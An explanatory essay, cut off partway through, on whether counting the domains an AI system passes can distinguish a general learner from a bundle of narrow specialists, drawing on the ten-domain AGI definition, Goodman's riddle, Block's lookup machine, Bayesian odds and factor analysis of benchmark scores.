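# Whether domain counts can tell one general learner from a bundle of narrow AI systems

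## What a domain count is, and three kinds of system that can score the same

A domain count measures how broad an AI system is. Evaluators list fields, such as law, mathematics and translation, test the system in each one, and count the fields in which it does well enough. The count quantifies the old contrast between narrow AI, which handles one kind of problem, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system roughly as versatile as a person. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the standard example of narrow AI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, separates two scales that people tend to conflate when they use the word "general": how many tasks a system can do, and how well it does each of them. A domain count uses both scales by setting a minimum level of performance and counting the fields in which the system reaches it.

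A domain count has a practical use because some proposals to restrict AI include a breadth threshold, a rule that applies once a system is competent in enough domains or tasks.

### Counting domains

A task is one piece of work with an agreed way of marking it, such as a contract to summarise or an integral to evaluate. A domain is a field of tasks that the evaluators treat as one unit. They combine the marks on a domain's tasks, often by averaging, into a score $s_d$, and they choose a pass mark $m$, the lowest score they will accept as competence. For a list of domains $D$, the domain count is

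$$N = \#\{\,d \in D : s_d \ge m\,\},$$

that is, the number of domains $d$ whose score reaches the mark. A system with 80% in law, 65% in mathematics and 40% in translation has a count of two if the mark is 60%, and a count of one if the mark is 70%.

A domain count depends on which domains people list and what pass mark they set. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on specialist tasks, lists 55 fields. GPQA, a well-known set of about 500 science questions, covers 8 of them, and Humanity's Last Exam, with about 2,500 questions, covers 20. A model that passed everything in GPQA would have a perfect count on GPQA's own list but 8 out of 55 on the longer one. The pass mark also changes the count. On Agents' Last Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both averaged about 50 to 55% on business and legal tasks, higher in computational mathematics and in agriculture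 and environment, and below 25% in education. Business and law would therefore count as passed with a mark of 50% but not with a mark of 60%.

Some measures take an average instead of a count. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, include one in a framework for judging whether a model that gives human-like answers also works in a human-like way. Their "generality" score uses five domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language, and a combined domain for sensory and motor abilities. In each, a model gets 1 if it covers the domain, 0.5 if it covers it partially and 0 otherwise. The score is then

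$$G = 0.5\,\bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}} + 0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}},$$

where $\bar{g}_{\text{cognitive}}$ is the mean over the four cognitive domains. Their test case is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and 0 for vision and for the sensory and motor domain. The cognitive mean is 0.75, and half of that is 0.375, which Da Pelo and colleagues report as 0.37.

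A plain count on the same marks would give three domains out of five, or 0.6. The gap comes entirely from giving bodily abilities half the weight, which also means that no system without sensors and limbs can score above 0.5. Half-marks also make two partially covered domains worth as much as one fully covered domain, whereas a plain count might credit neither. $G$ does not measure how the model works inside. Da Pelo and colleagues score that separately, and Centaur got only 0.17 out of 1 on that measure.

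### The ten-domain definition of AGI

A much fuller breadth measure comes from a group of more than thirty researchers. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. The domains are therefore abilities such as memory and hearing, where a list for professional work would have fields such as law. Each of the ten carries 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

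| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that habit alone cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
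| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points within each domain are divided further. In mathematics, each of the five branches gets 2 points. In on-the-spot reasoning, 4 points go to induction, 2 to deduction, 2 to working out what other people believe, 1 to planning and 1 to "adaptation", which means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses. GPT-5 scored 0 on adaptation. The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so graders mark by hand with the best tests available, and two careful graders could reach different totals.

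The total is a sum of points, but the table can also be used to count the domains a model passes, and that count depends heavily on the pass mark. GPT-5 passes two domains if the mark is all 10 points, five if it is 6, and eight if it is 4. At the same marks, GPT-4 passes zero, two and four. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 4 of those ten were for transcribing speech. A developer could have earned those 4 by attaching a separate speech program to an otherwise unchanged model, unless the grader ruled out such additions.

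These scores are now old, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it ran inside software that let it act as an agent, but doubted that it would reach 100. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra has many results on other tests, but none of them converts into a score on the ten domains. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists, among others, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

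Hendrycks and colleagues warn that, on their own measure, strengths in one area can cover for weaknesses in another, which they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store new memories can still appear to remember a whole software project by keeping it in its context window, the text it can attend to at one time. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. They argue that both workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. The total score can further hide weaknesses, since a system could score 90 with zero for long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to the equal weights, because a system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points towards general intelligence even if it retains nothing between sessions.

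*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out an advantage of the fixed list. Psychologists settled its structure beforehand, so a developer cannot pass by picking the domains in which its system excels. But the paper also notes that breadth here means covering the listed domains and does not require ability to carry over to new conditions. Some of the ten domains, especially on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, do involve novelty or learning, but each counts no more toward the total than reading or speed.

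### Three systems that pass all ten

Suppose an examiner tests three systems in ten fields of work, including law, chemistry, accounting and translation, and all three pass every test. Each has a domain count of ten. They look alike to a user, who types a request and gets a competent answer from any of them.

The first box contains a general learner, a system that can acquire skills from limited experience in many domains it was not prepared for. The second contains a bundle of ten specialised systems that share one interface, with a router that sends each task to a specialist. The third contains a broadly trained model, a single model whose training data covered all ten domains.

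Now the examiner adds an eleventh domain, a dance notation that a choreographer invented and has never published. Each system gets a hundred lines of the notation, each paired with a plain description of the movement, and must then describe the movements in fifty new lines.

The general learner should work out what the signs mean and how they combine, and should pass or come close. Its score should rise as it sees more examples. If it failed, we could conclude little from that alone, because a hundred examples might be too few for anyone. A sensible examiner would give the same hundred to some people for comparison.

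The bundle has no specialist in dance notation, so its router will pick whichever specialist seems nearest, perhaps the translator, which will treat the signs as text in an unfamiliar language. A fixed bundle, which cannot add a specialist for a new kind of task, should score poorly, and about the same with the hundred examples as without them, because no part of it can use them. This assumes that the specialists are themselves narrow. A "translator" that could pick up new languages from a page of examples would be a learner. An extensible bundle can build new specialists, so it could train one on the hundred pairs. Its result would depend on how well it can build a working specialist from so little data.

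The broadly trained model's result is hard to predict. Its ten passes may rest on methods that carry over to a new field, such as inferring a grammar from examples, or on patterns peculiar to the ten fields it trained on. The result also depends on how close the new field is to its training data. If that data included musical scores and older dance notations, the model would already have learned much of what the test requires, and it might read the choreographer's signs easily but fail in a field with no related training data. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the same difficulty within a single field. A good score on legal questions is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "answering legal questions from a supplied text". The two descriptions predict different results only on a job that requires something more, such as finding the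 current law.

Real systems fall between these types. An extensible bundle that could build a sound specialist for almost any new field from a hundred examples would be a general learner for most purposes, though its builder would do the learning. A broadly trained model can also come closer to being a general learner. ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 puts AI agents into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so they have to discover the goal as well as reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer interactions than the test's human baseline to carry out a solution. That is good evidence that a model with very broad training can also learn quickly, at least in environments of this kind.

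The ARC-AGI-3 results also raise the question of what to count as the system. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. An examiner could reasonably report either figure as the model's score. An examiner could also mistakenly credit one system with the work of two. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and checked the proof. AGI Society cautions against attributing the combined work to Astra alone.

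Retention makes the types even harder to tell apart. Khoja and Hiscott described the models of 2025 as "frozen" after training. Such a model loses whatever it picks up in one conversation when the next begins. It might read the dance notation perfectly with the hundred examples in the conversation, but have to start over in a new conversation the next morning. The examiner has to decide beforehand whether that counts as having acquired the skill.

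People who want AI kept to tools and narrow systems look for a breadth measure because they need somewhere to draw the line, and breadth is a plausible place. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range than a human's will remain a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything a person can might act as an independent agent, possibly leading to explosive economic growth or human disempowerment. Outsiders can also compute a domain count from test results without seeing the system's code or training data. (Narrow systems can still be dangerous, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen could arrive before AGI.) For people who want to keep AI narrow, the differences between the three systems could matter more than their shared count. A fixed bundle of ten specialists does ten things, which inspectors can examine one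 by one, and it is close to what advocates of narrow AI say they want. A general learner's abilities on the day of the test are a poor guide to what it will be able to do a month later, and it may learn to work in fields that nobody would have approved. A threshold of ten domains would restrict both the bundle and a general learner that scored ten, but it would allow a general learner that had so far picked up only four.

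## Why passing many domains fits more than one explanation

A general learner, a bundle of narrow systems and a broadly trained model can all pass the same ten domains, so a count of ten fits each of them equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and is not enough to choose between them.

1. A domain count summarises results on a finite list of tests.
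2. A system with a general ability should pass the tests on the list. A system with a separate narrow ability for each listed domain should pass them too.
3. As far as test results go, the two explanations make different predictions only about untested cases.
4. A result favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first than under the second.
5. So the passes favour neither explanation, and adding more domains of the same kind will not change that.

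Two domains are "of the same kind" here if a developer could have prepared for both in the same way before the test, by buying a specialist or collecting training data. Suppose the examiner announces in spring that the autumn test will also cover patent law, astronomy and Portuguese. In autumn all three systems pass in thirteen domains, and the bundle has thirteen specialists. The new domains have little in common as subjects, but passing them is the same kind of evidence as passing the first ten.

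The narrow explanation can seem ad hoc because it needs another specialist each time the system passes another test. That objection is fair when someone adds the specialist only after seeing the result, but it is weak when developers knew the list of tests in advance, because the narrow explanation then also predicted the passes.

### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that the problem extends well beyond tests. We normally think that each green emerald we find supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some date $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. (No stone has to change colour.) Every green emerald examined before $t$ is therefore also grue, and fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Examining more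 emeralds before $t$ would not help us choose between the two claims, because they disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before $t$, which should be green on the first claim and blue on the second.

Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that learning from experience requires a distinction between "projectible" predicates, which we may extend to new cases, and those we may not. Goodman's answer was that "green" has a long history of successful predictions and "grue" has none. By that standard, a pass in a law exam deserves more trust when a person earns it than when an AI system does, because examiners have long experience of what people who pass can do afterwards. They have much less experience with AI systems, and the systems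 keep changing.

AI systems also differ from emeralds because the odd-looking hypothesis is often realistic for them. We know of no process that would make emeralds grue, but a developer can easily assemble specialists to match a list of tests, or train a model on data from every domain in the list.

In 2026 Reynolds applied the riddle to multi-domain tests of AI. Passes in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit a general capability, but they also fit a system that does well only when the format is familiar, only when its training data overlapped with the test, or only on short tasks without tools. "Domain count alone doesn't select among them," Reynolds writes of these explanations. An evaluator needs evidence for the rule of extension, which takes us from the tested cases to the untested ones. To get it, the evaluator has to vary the suspected condition or sample the cases that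 the claim is about.

Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that wants software to draft memos on two questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed worker should get. The firm tries 200 requests of each type. It also runs every request a second time with irrelevant but similar-looking cases placed near the top of the search results. This doesn't change the right answer, so it tests whether the software follows rank instead of relevance. In the made-up results from the ordinary runs, 1 of the 200 termination memos still has a serious defect after a lawyer's review, compared with 18 of the 200 notice memos. A list of domains would probably put both questions under "employment law". The pooled defect rate is under 5%, even though the rate for notice memos is 9%.

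Real data show something similar. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, whose figures Reynolds reports, added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons across models and benchmarks. Across these comparisons, the median change in average score was less than one percentage point, but the median change in scores on individual questions was nearly seven points, with some rising and others falling. A domain count uses only the averages, so it would miss most of this movement.

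Reynolds accepts that a finite list can support modest claims, such as how a system will do on further questions written by the same rules. Reynolds also considers correlations between domain scores across many systems stronger evidence than a domain count, though not proof of unlimited reach.

### A machine that looks up its answers

An examiner can get around the argument so far by testing something off the list, but that would not expose the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. In his thought experiment, programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When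 the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored string that begins with it and types that string's second sentence. The judge answers, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers had thought of it. Block contrasted it with a machine that has mechanisms for learning and solving problems, whose intelligence would be its own even though people had built it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

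Block's table is much harder to detect than a fixed bundle. It contains replies for every possible hour of typing, including an hour in which the judge explains an invented dance notation and asks for a translation, so no typed test of that length could expose it. A fixed bundle would probably fail to translate the notation, so an examiner can detect it without looking inside.

Another of Block's examples is closer to a bundle. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He is in effect a router, so he can play brilliantly without understanding chess. Whether the room contains a third strong player depends on whether we count Jones alone or together with the grandmasters whose moves he copies. The combined system plays good chess, and a regulator concerned with what a system can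 do may not care where the skill comes from. But copying moves would not help Jones play a game that neither grandmaster knows.

The full table would be too large to build. Block took an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, or combining a smaller table with the keyword tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist. But he conceded that these measures only postpone the explosion in size.

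The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how soon the table would run out of space. He put the storage capacity of the universe at a generous $10^{200}$ bits. The table roughly doubles with each extra bit of conversation, so a store of that size covers about $\log_2 10^{200}$, or roughly 670, bits of conversation. English carries about one bit per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the table would run out after about 800 words. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) also allows for the time signals need to cross the store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius with a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is about 5.6 seconds.

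None of this rules out a bundle. Block's table is impossible because it must hold a separate reply for every possible conversation. A bundle needs only one specialist per listed domain, and each specialist can work out answers it has never stored. If each takes up a terabyte, a thousand of them take up a petabyte, or $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, which would fit into eight litres at that density of a terabit per cubic centimetre. Ten would fit into less than a tenth of a litre. The storage a bundle needs grows in proportion to the number of domains, while Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

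The same goes for Pruss's (2024) proposal to keep the Turing test but limit the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a person's. The limit would exclude the giant table. It would exclude a bundle only if the specialists' combined memory exceeded the limit, and it would also exclude a general learner with that much memory.

A size argument against a bundle begins to apply if the test mixes domains. The 55 fields of Agents' Last Exam make 1,485 pairs and 26,235 triples, so a bundle that needed a separate specialist for every combination would soon become very large. An orchestrator might avoid this by dividing a mixed task among the specialists it already has.

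Shieber's argument also depends on how the judge chooses questions. A machine that stored answers only to the questions the judge asked would need very little memory, so the judge has to sample from everything that anyone could ask. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board with a red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region is probably large. A system that could handle fewer than half of all possible questions would have less than about a 1 in 500 chance of sensibly answering 75% of 100 random questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in $10^{27}$.

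Domain tests rarely meet this condition. Nobody has a complete list of domains to draw from at random, and the examiner usually announces the chosen ones in advance. Shieber discusses the "cooked demo", in which the judge asks only about topics that the machine's programmers have prepared. Such a conversation gives no information about what the machine can do in general.

### How much passes shift the odds

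A defender of domain counts can accept all of this and reply that evidence need not settle a question to be useful. It only has to shift the odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a learner ($L$) against a bundle ($B$) after a result $E$ are

$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is what the test contributes. The probabilities below are made up for illustration. The last column is for a broadly trained model that is not a general learner. The bundle gets 0.1 rather than 0 because a specialist in a neighbouring field might happen to succeed.

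| Chance of passing | General learner | Fixed bundle | Broadly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One announced domain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One unannounced domain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Three unannounced domains | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.216 |

If the test domains are announced in advance, one general learner and a bundle of narrow systems are equally likely to pass them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and passing any number of these domains does not change the odds between the two explanations.

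Unannounced domains are far more informative about the bundle. Three passes favour the learner over the bundle by 512 to 1, but over the broadly trained model by only about 2.4 to 1. An examiner who initially thought all three types equally likely would now put the learner at 70%, the broadly trained model at 30% and the bundle at about 0.1%. But an examiner who initially thought a broadly trained model ten times as likely as a learner would still favour the broadly trained model by about 4 to 1.

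More unannounced tests would help distinguish a general learner from the broadly trained model, but it would take many of them. The learner has a 0.2 chance of failing each test and the broadly trained model has a 0.4 chance, so each failure halves the odds in favour of the learner. In fifty unannounced domains, a learner would pass about forty and fail about ten, a result that favours it over the broadly trained model by 97 to 1. Three passes and one failure are enough to favour it over the bundle by 114 to 1.

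These figures assume that, for a given type of system, results in different domains are independent. But three invented notations might all test the same ability. If a system that passes one always passes the other two, three passes are no more evidence than one, and the advantage over the bundle falls from 512:1 to 8:1.

Keeping the domains secret matters even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the three domains leaked and the developer prepared for all of them, in which case the probabilities for announced domains apply. The 512 to 1 ratio then drops to about 62 to 1, because a leak is now the most likely way for a bundle to have passed. If the chance of a leak is 50%, the ratio is only 1.7 to 1.

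A long list therefore helps mainly when developers cannot prepare for all of it. If an examiner secretly draws ten domains from a published list of 1,000, a bundle with specialists for half the list has about a 50% chance of passing each one, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of passing all ten. A learner that passes each with probability 0.9 has about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Ten passes would favour the learner by about 350 to 1. But if the bundle has specialists for all 1,000 domains, the ratio returns to 1.

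Long lists also magnify small errors in the assumptions. If the learner's chance of passing in an announced domain were 0.95 and the bundle's 0.9, a hundred passes would favour the learner by 223 to 1. But the two numbers could plausibly be the other way round, since a specialist may well be better in its own field, and then the same hundred passes would favour the bundle by 223 to 1. An examiner would need to know these probabilities to within a few percentage points before drawing any conclusion from such a long run of passes, and there is no obvious source for that knowledge.

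Publication gradually moves a domain from the second row of the table to the first. The dance notation can separate a learner from a fixed bundle the first time an examiner uses it. Once developers know it is on the list, they can add a narrow system for it or include examples in the next model's training data. A pass is then weak evidence of how the system would handle a notation it had never seen. A regulator who publishes the full list so that companies know what to expect loses most of the evidence the count could have provided about the type of system.

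## What the pattern of scores adds to a count

Giving many systems the same tests from a published list of domains can still produce evidence that a domain count leaves out. Evaluators can check whether the systems that do well in law also tend to do well in chemistry. If they do, an obvious explanation is that every test partly measures some broad ability, which the systems have in different amounts. Psychologists have argued over this inference for more than a century, because human test scores show the same pattern.

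### The positive manifold and the general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 if there is no such trend, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a general factor, $g$. On this account, each test score has one part that depends on $g$ and another part peculiar to that test. If $a_i$ measures how strongly test $i$ depends on $g$, two tests should correlate at

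$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j,$$

because $g$ is the only thing they have in common.

Studies of AI often use a related summary, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as any single number can. Suppose evaluators rescale $k$ tests so that each has a variance of 1, and every pair of tests correlates at $r$. If $r$ is not negative, the first component's share of the total variance is

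$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

The share is one twelfth, or about 8%, if the twelve tests are unrelated, and 100% if they all rank and space the systems identically.

A large share shows that one overall score would summarise the systems well, but not why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates "psychometric $g$", the statistical regularity, from "psychological $g$", a single capacity that causes it. Telling a general learner from a bundle of narrow systems requires evidence of psychological $g$, but the correlations directly establish only psychometric $g$.

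### Correlated scores without a general ability

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, thought Spearman had overlooked a simpler possibility. Spearman had considered factors shared by only some of the tests, but assumed that they do not overlap. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) imagined one factor common to tests a, b and c, and another common to tests c, d and e, so that test c involves both. He wrote that with such overlaps "an excellent hierarchy can be obtained without any General Factor". The hierarchy is the orderly pattern of correlations that Spearman took as the sign of $g$. According to *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, Thomson started from dice experiments and later developed a theory in which tests sample from a pool of "bonds". Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived discussion of the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's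 Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

Suppose AI systems can have 1,000 small abilities, such as reading a table, converting units or spotting an exception in a rule. Systems differ in how good they are at each one, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. Each test draws on 600 of these abilities, chosen at random and weighted equally. Any two tests will then share about 360 abilities, since the second includes about 60% of the first test's 600. The expected correlation between their scores is the shared fraction, 360/600, or 0.6.

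With twelve such tests, the first component accounts for $1 + 11 \times 0.6 = 7.6$ of the 12 units of total variance, or about 63%. An analyst who saw only the scores might well conclude that a general ability explained most of the differences between the systems, although the example contains only 1,000 unrelated elements.

More tests would not reveal the mistake. If test $i$ samples a proportion $p_i$ of the elements and test $j$ a proportion $p_j$, their expected correlation is

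$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

This is Spearman's formula with $a_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. Apart from chance variation in the overlaps, the two accounts predict the same table of correlations, so this is a second case of underdetermination, this time for a whole population of systems.

A defender of the general factor could answer that a system's total stock of elements is itself a kind of general ability. It is useful for prediction. In the example, a system's total on the twelve tests would correlate at about 0.75 with its score on a thirteenth test drawn from the same pool. So correlated scores, unlike a bare count, can support a forecast about an untested domain, provided that domain draws on the same pool. But a large stock of elements does not imply any ability to acquire new ones, which is what distinguishes a general learner.

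Bundles can produce the same pattern with even less in common. Suppose fifty companies each sell a bundle of twelve specialists, and every specialist is a separate program with its own training data. The companies differ only in budget, and richer ones buy better data and more computing power for all twelve specialists. If budget accounts for 60% of the variation in each domain and independent luck accounts for the rest, every pair of domains will correlate at 0.6, and the first component will again account for about 63% of the variance. Budget is a real general factor here, but improving one company's law specialist would do nothing for its chemistry specialist.

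If companies had spread their money and talent unevenly across unrelated specialists, a strong law score would not predict a strong chemistry score. A positive manifold, in which scores across domains correlate positively, is evidence against that arrangement. It is much weaker evidence against bundles whose makers differ in overall resources, because a maker with more resources could build better specialists in every domain. An analyst can test that possibility only by comparing systems with similar resources.

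### Language models rise and fall together

The best-known study of the question, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), covers models that are now several generations old. It started with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Each model had twelve test scores, covering reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. The models averaged only 18% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

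All the correlations were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. Human tests typically average 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Thomson's model would give the same share if each test sampled about two thirds of the elements. (A factor's share covers only what the tests have in common, so it is a little lower than the first component's: 60% compared with 63% in Thomson's example.)

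The twelve scores were also less varied than they might seem. Nine came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and the three specialist-knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the general factor. They had expected four groups of abilities beneath it, but that statistical model failed, and their final one had only one group, which combined knowledge with reading. The number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Model size may therefore partly account for the general factor, as budget does in the example of the fifty companies.

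Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". A test of intelligence needs novel problems, and a model may have learned how to do the tested tasks during training, in which case its score would reflect achievement. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 that IBM had designed Watson for that game and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether "intelligence" or "achievement" fits language models better.

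### How many different things the tests measure

If scores rise and fall together, a long list of domains may contain only a few separate measurements. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how few with a quantity they call effective dimensionality. They start from a table of which models passed which tasks, subtract each task's average pass rate, and split the remaining variation into principal components. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of variance in component $i$, then

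$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

One component with all the variance gives an effective dimensionality of 1, and five components with equal shares give 5.

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. A popular leaderboard with six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, and two of the six benchmarks correlated at 0.96. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had an effective dimensionality of only 1.1, although its 14 subjects include biology and economics. BigCodeBench, labeled simply "practical coding", had 29, though only about eight or nine of those dimensions exceeded what shuffled data would produce. The number of subjects on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many different ways the tests can separate models.

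Dropping the redundant domains to save money would be reasonable for ranking ordinary language models but risky for detecting bundles. Chemistry and biology scores might correlate almost perfectly across thousands of single models, yet a bundle with a biology specialist and no chemistry specialist would pass biology and fail chemistry. The shorter list would also be cheaper for a developer to cover with specialists.

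A low effective dimensionality also does not mean that there are few underlying abilities. Thomson's twelve tests would have an effective dimensionality of about 2.4, even though 1,000 independent elements produced the scores. Sha and Zhao warn against reading the number as a literal count of capabilities and stress that it depends on which models an analyst includes.

In Sha and Zhao's data, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated at about +0.5 with scores on a reasoning test called MuSR across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models do better on both tests. They prove that within the smaller group, no total that gives both tests positive weight can correlate above 0.42 with both. This is about as close as real data come to the case of the fifty companies, because size raises both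 scores and the positive correlation can disappear in a different selection of models.

### Taking out the effect of time

Release date creates a similar problem. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, so scores in a sample that mixes old and new models will correlate positively even if the separate abilities have little to do with each other.

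Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, and the first principal component of their scores explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer removed the linear time trend from each benchmark, that share fell to 77%, and the correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the pattern.

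Krakauer also looked at each period separately, using four benchmarks for general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

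Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories at first all built ever larger models on more data, then diverged as they added tools, specialised training and long chains of reasoning. That may be right, but the fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence for it. The 64% figure comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores for a period with seven models, the first component reached 64% or more about one time in twenty, and with four models chance would produce a share that high more often. The fall could also be a ceiling effect. Once every leading model scores above 90% on a benchmark, the small differences that remain are largely noise, which does not correlate across benchmarks. On the five-benchmark set, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods on the four benchmarks, the share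 stayed above 90%.

Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between abilities. After the first component was subtracted from the five-benchmark scores, 7 of the 10 correlations became negative, with a mean of −0.24, but the subtraction itself would produce such a result. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, the mean correlation has to be about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as those between grade-school mathematics and programming and between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

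The size of the time effect remains uncertain in a larger and more recent sample. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot of 421 model configurations, some of which can be the same model with different reasoning settings. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" tests measure something that academic tests do not.

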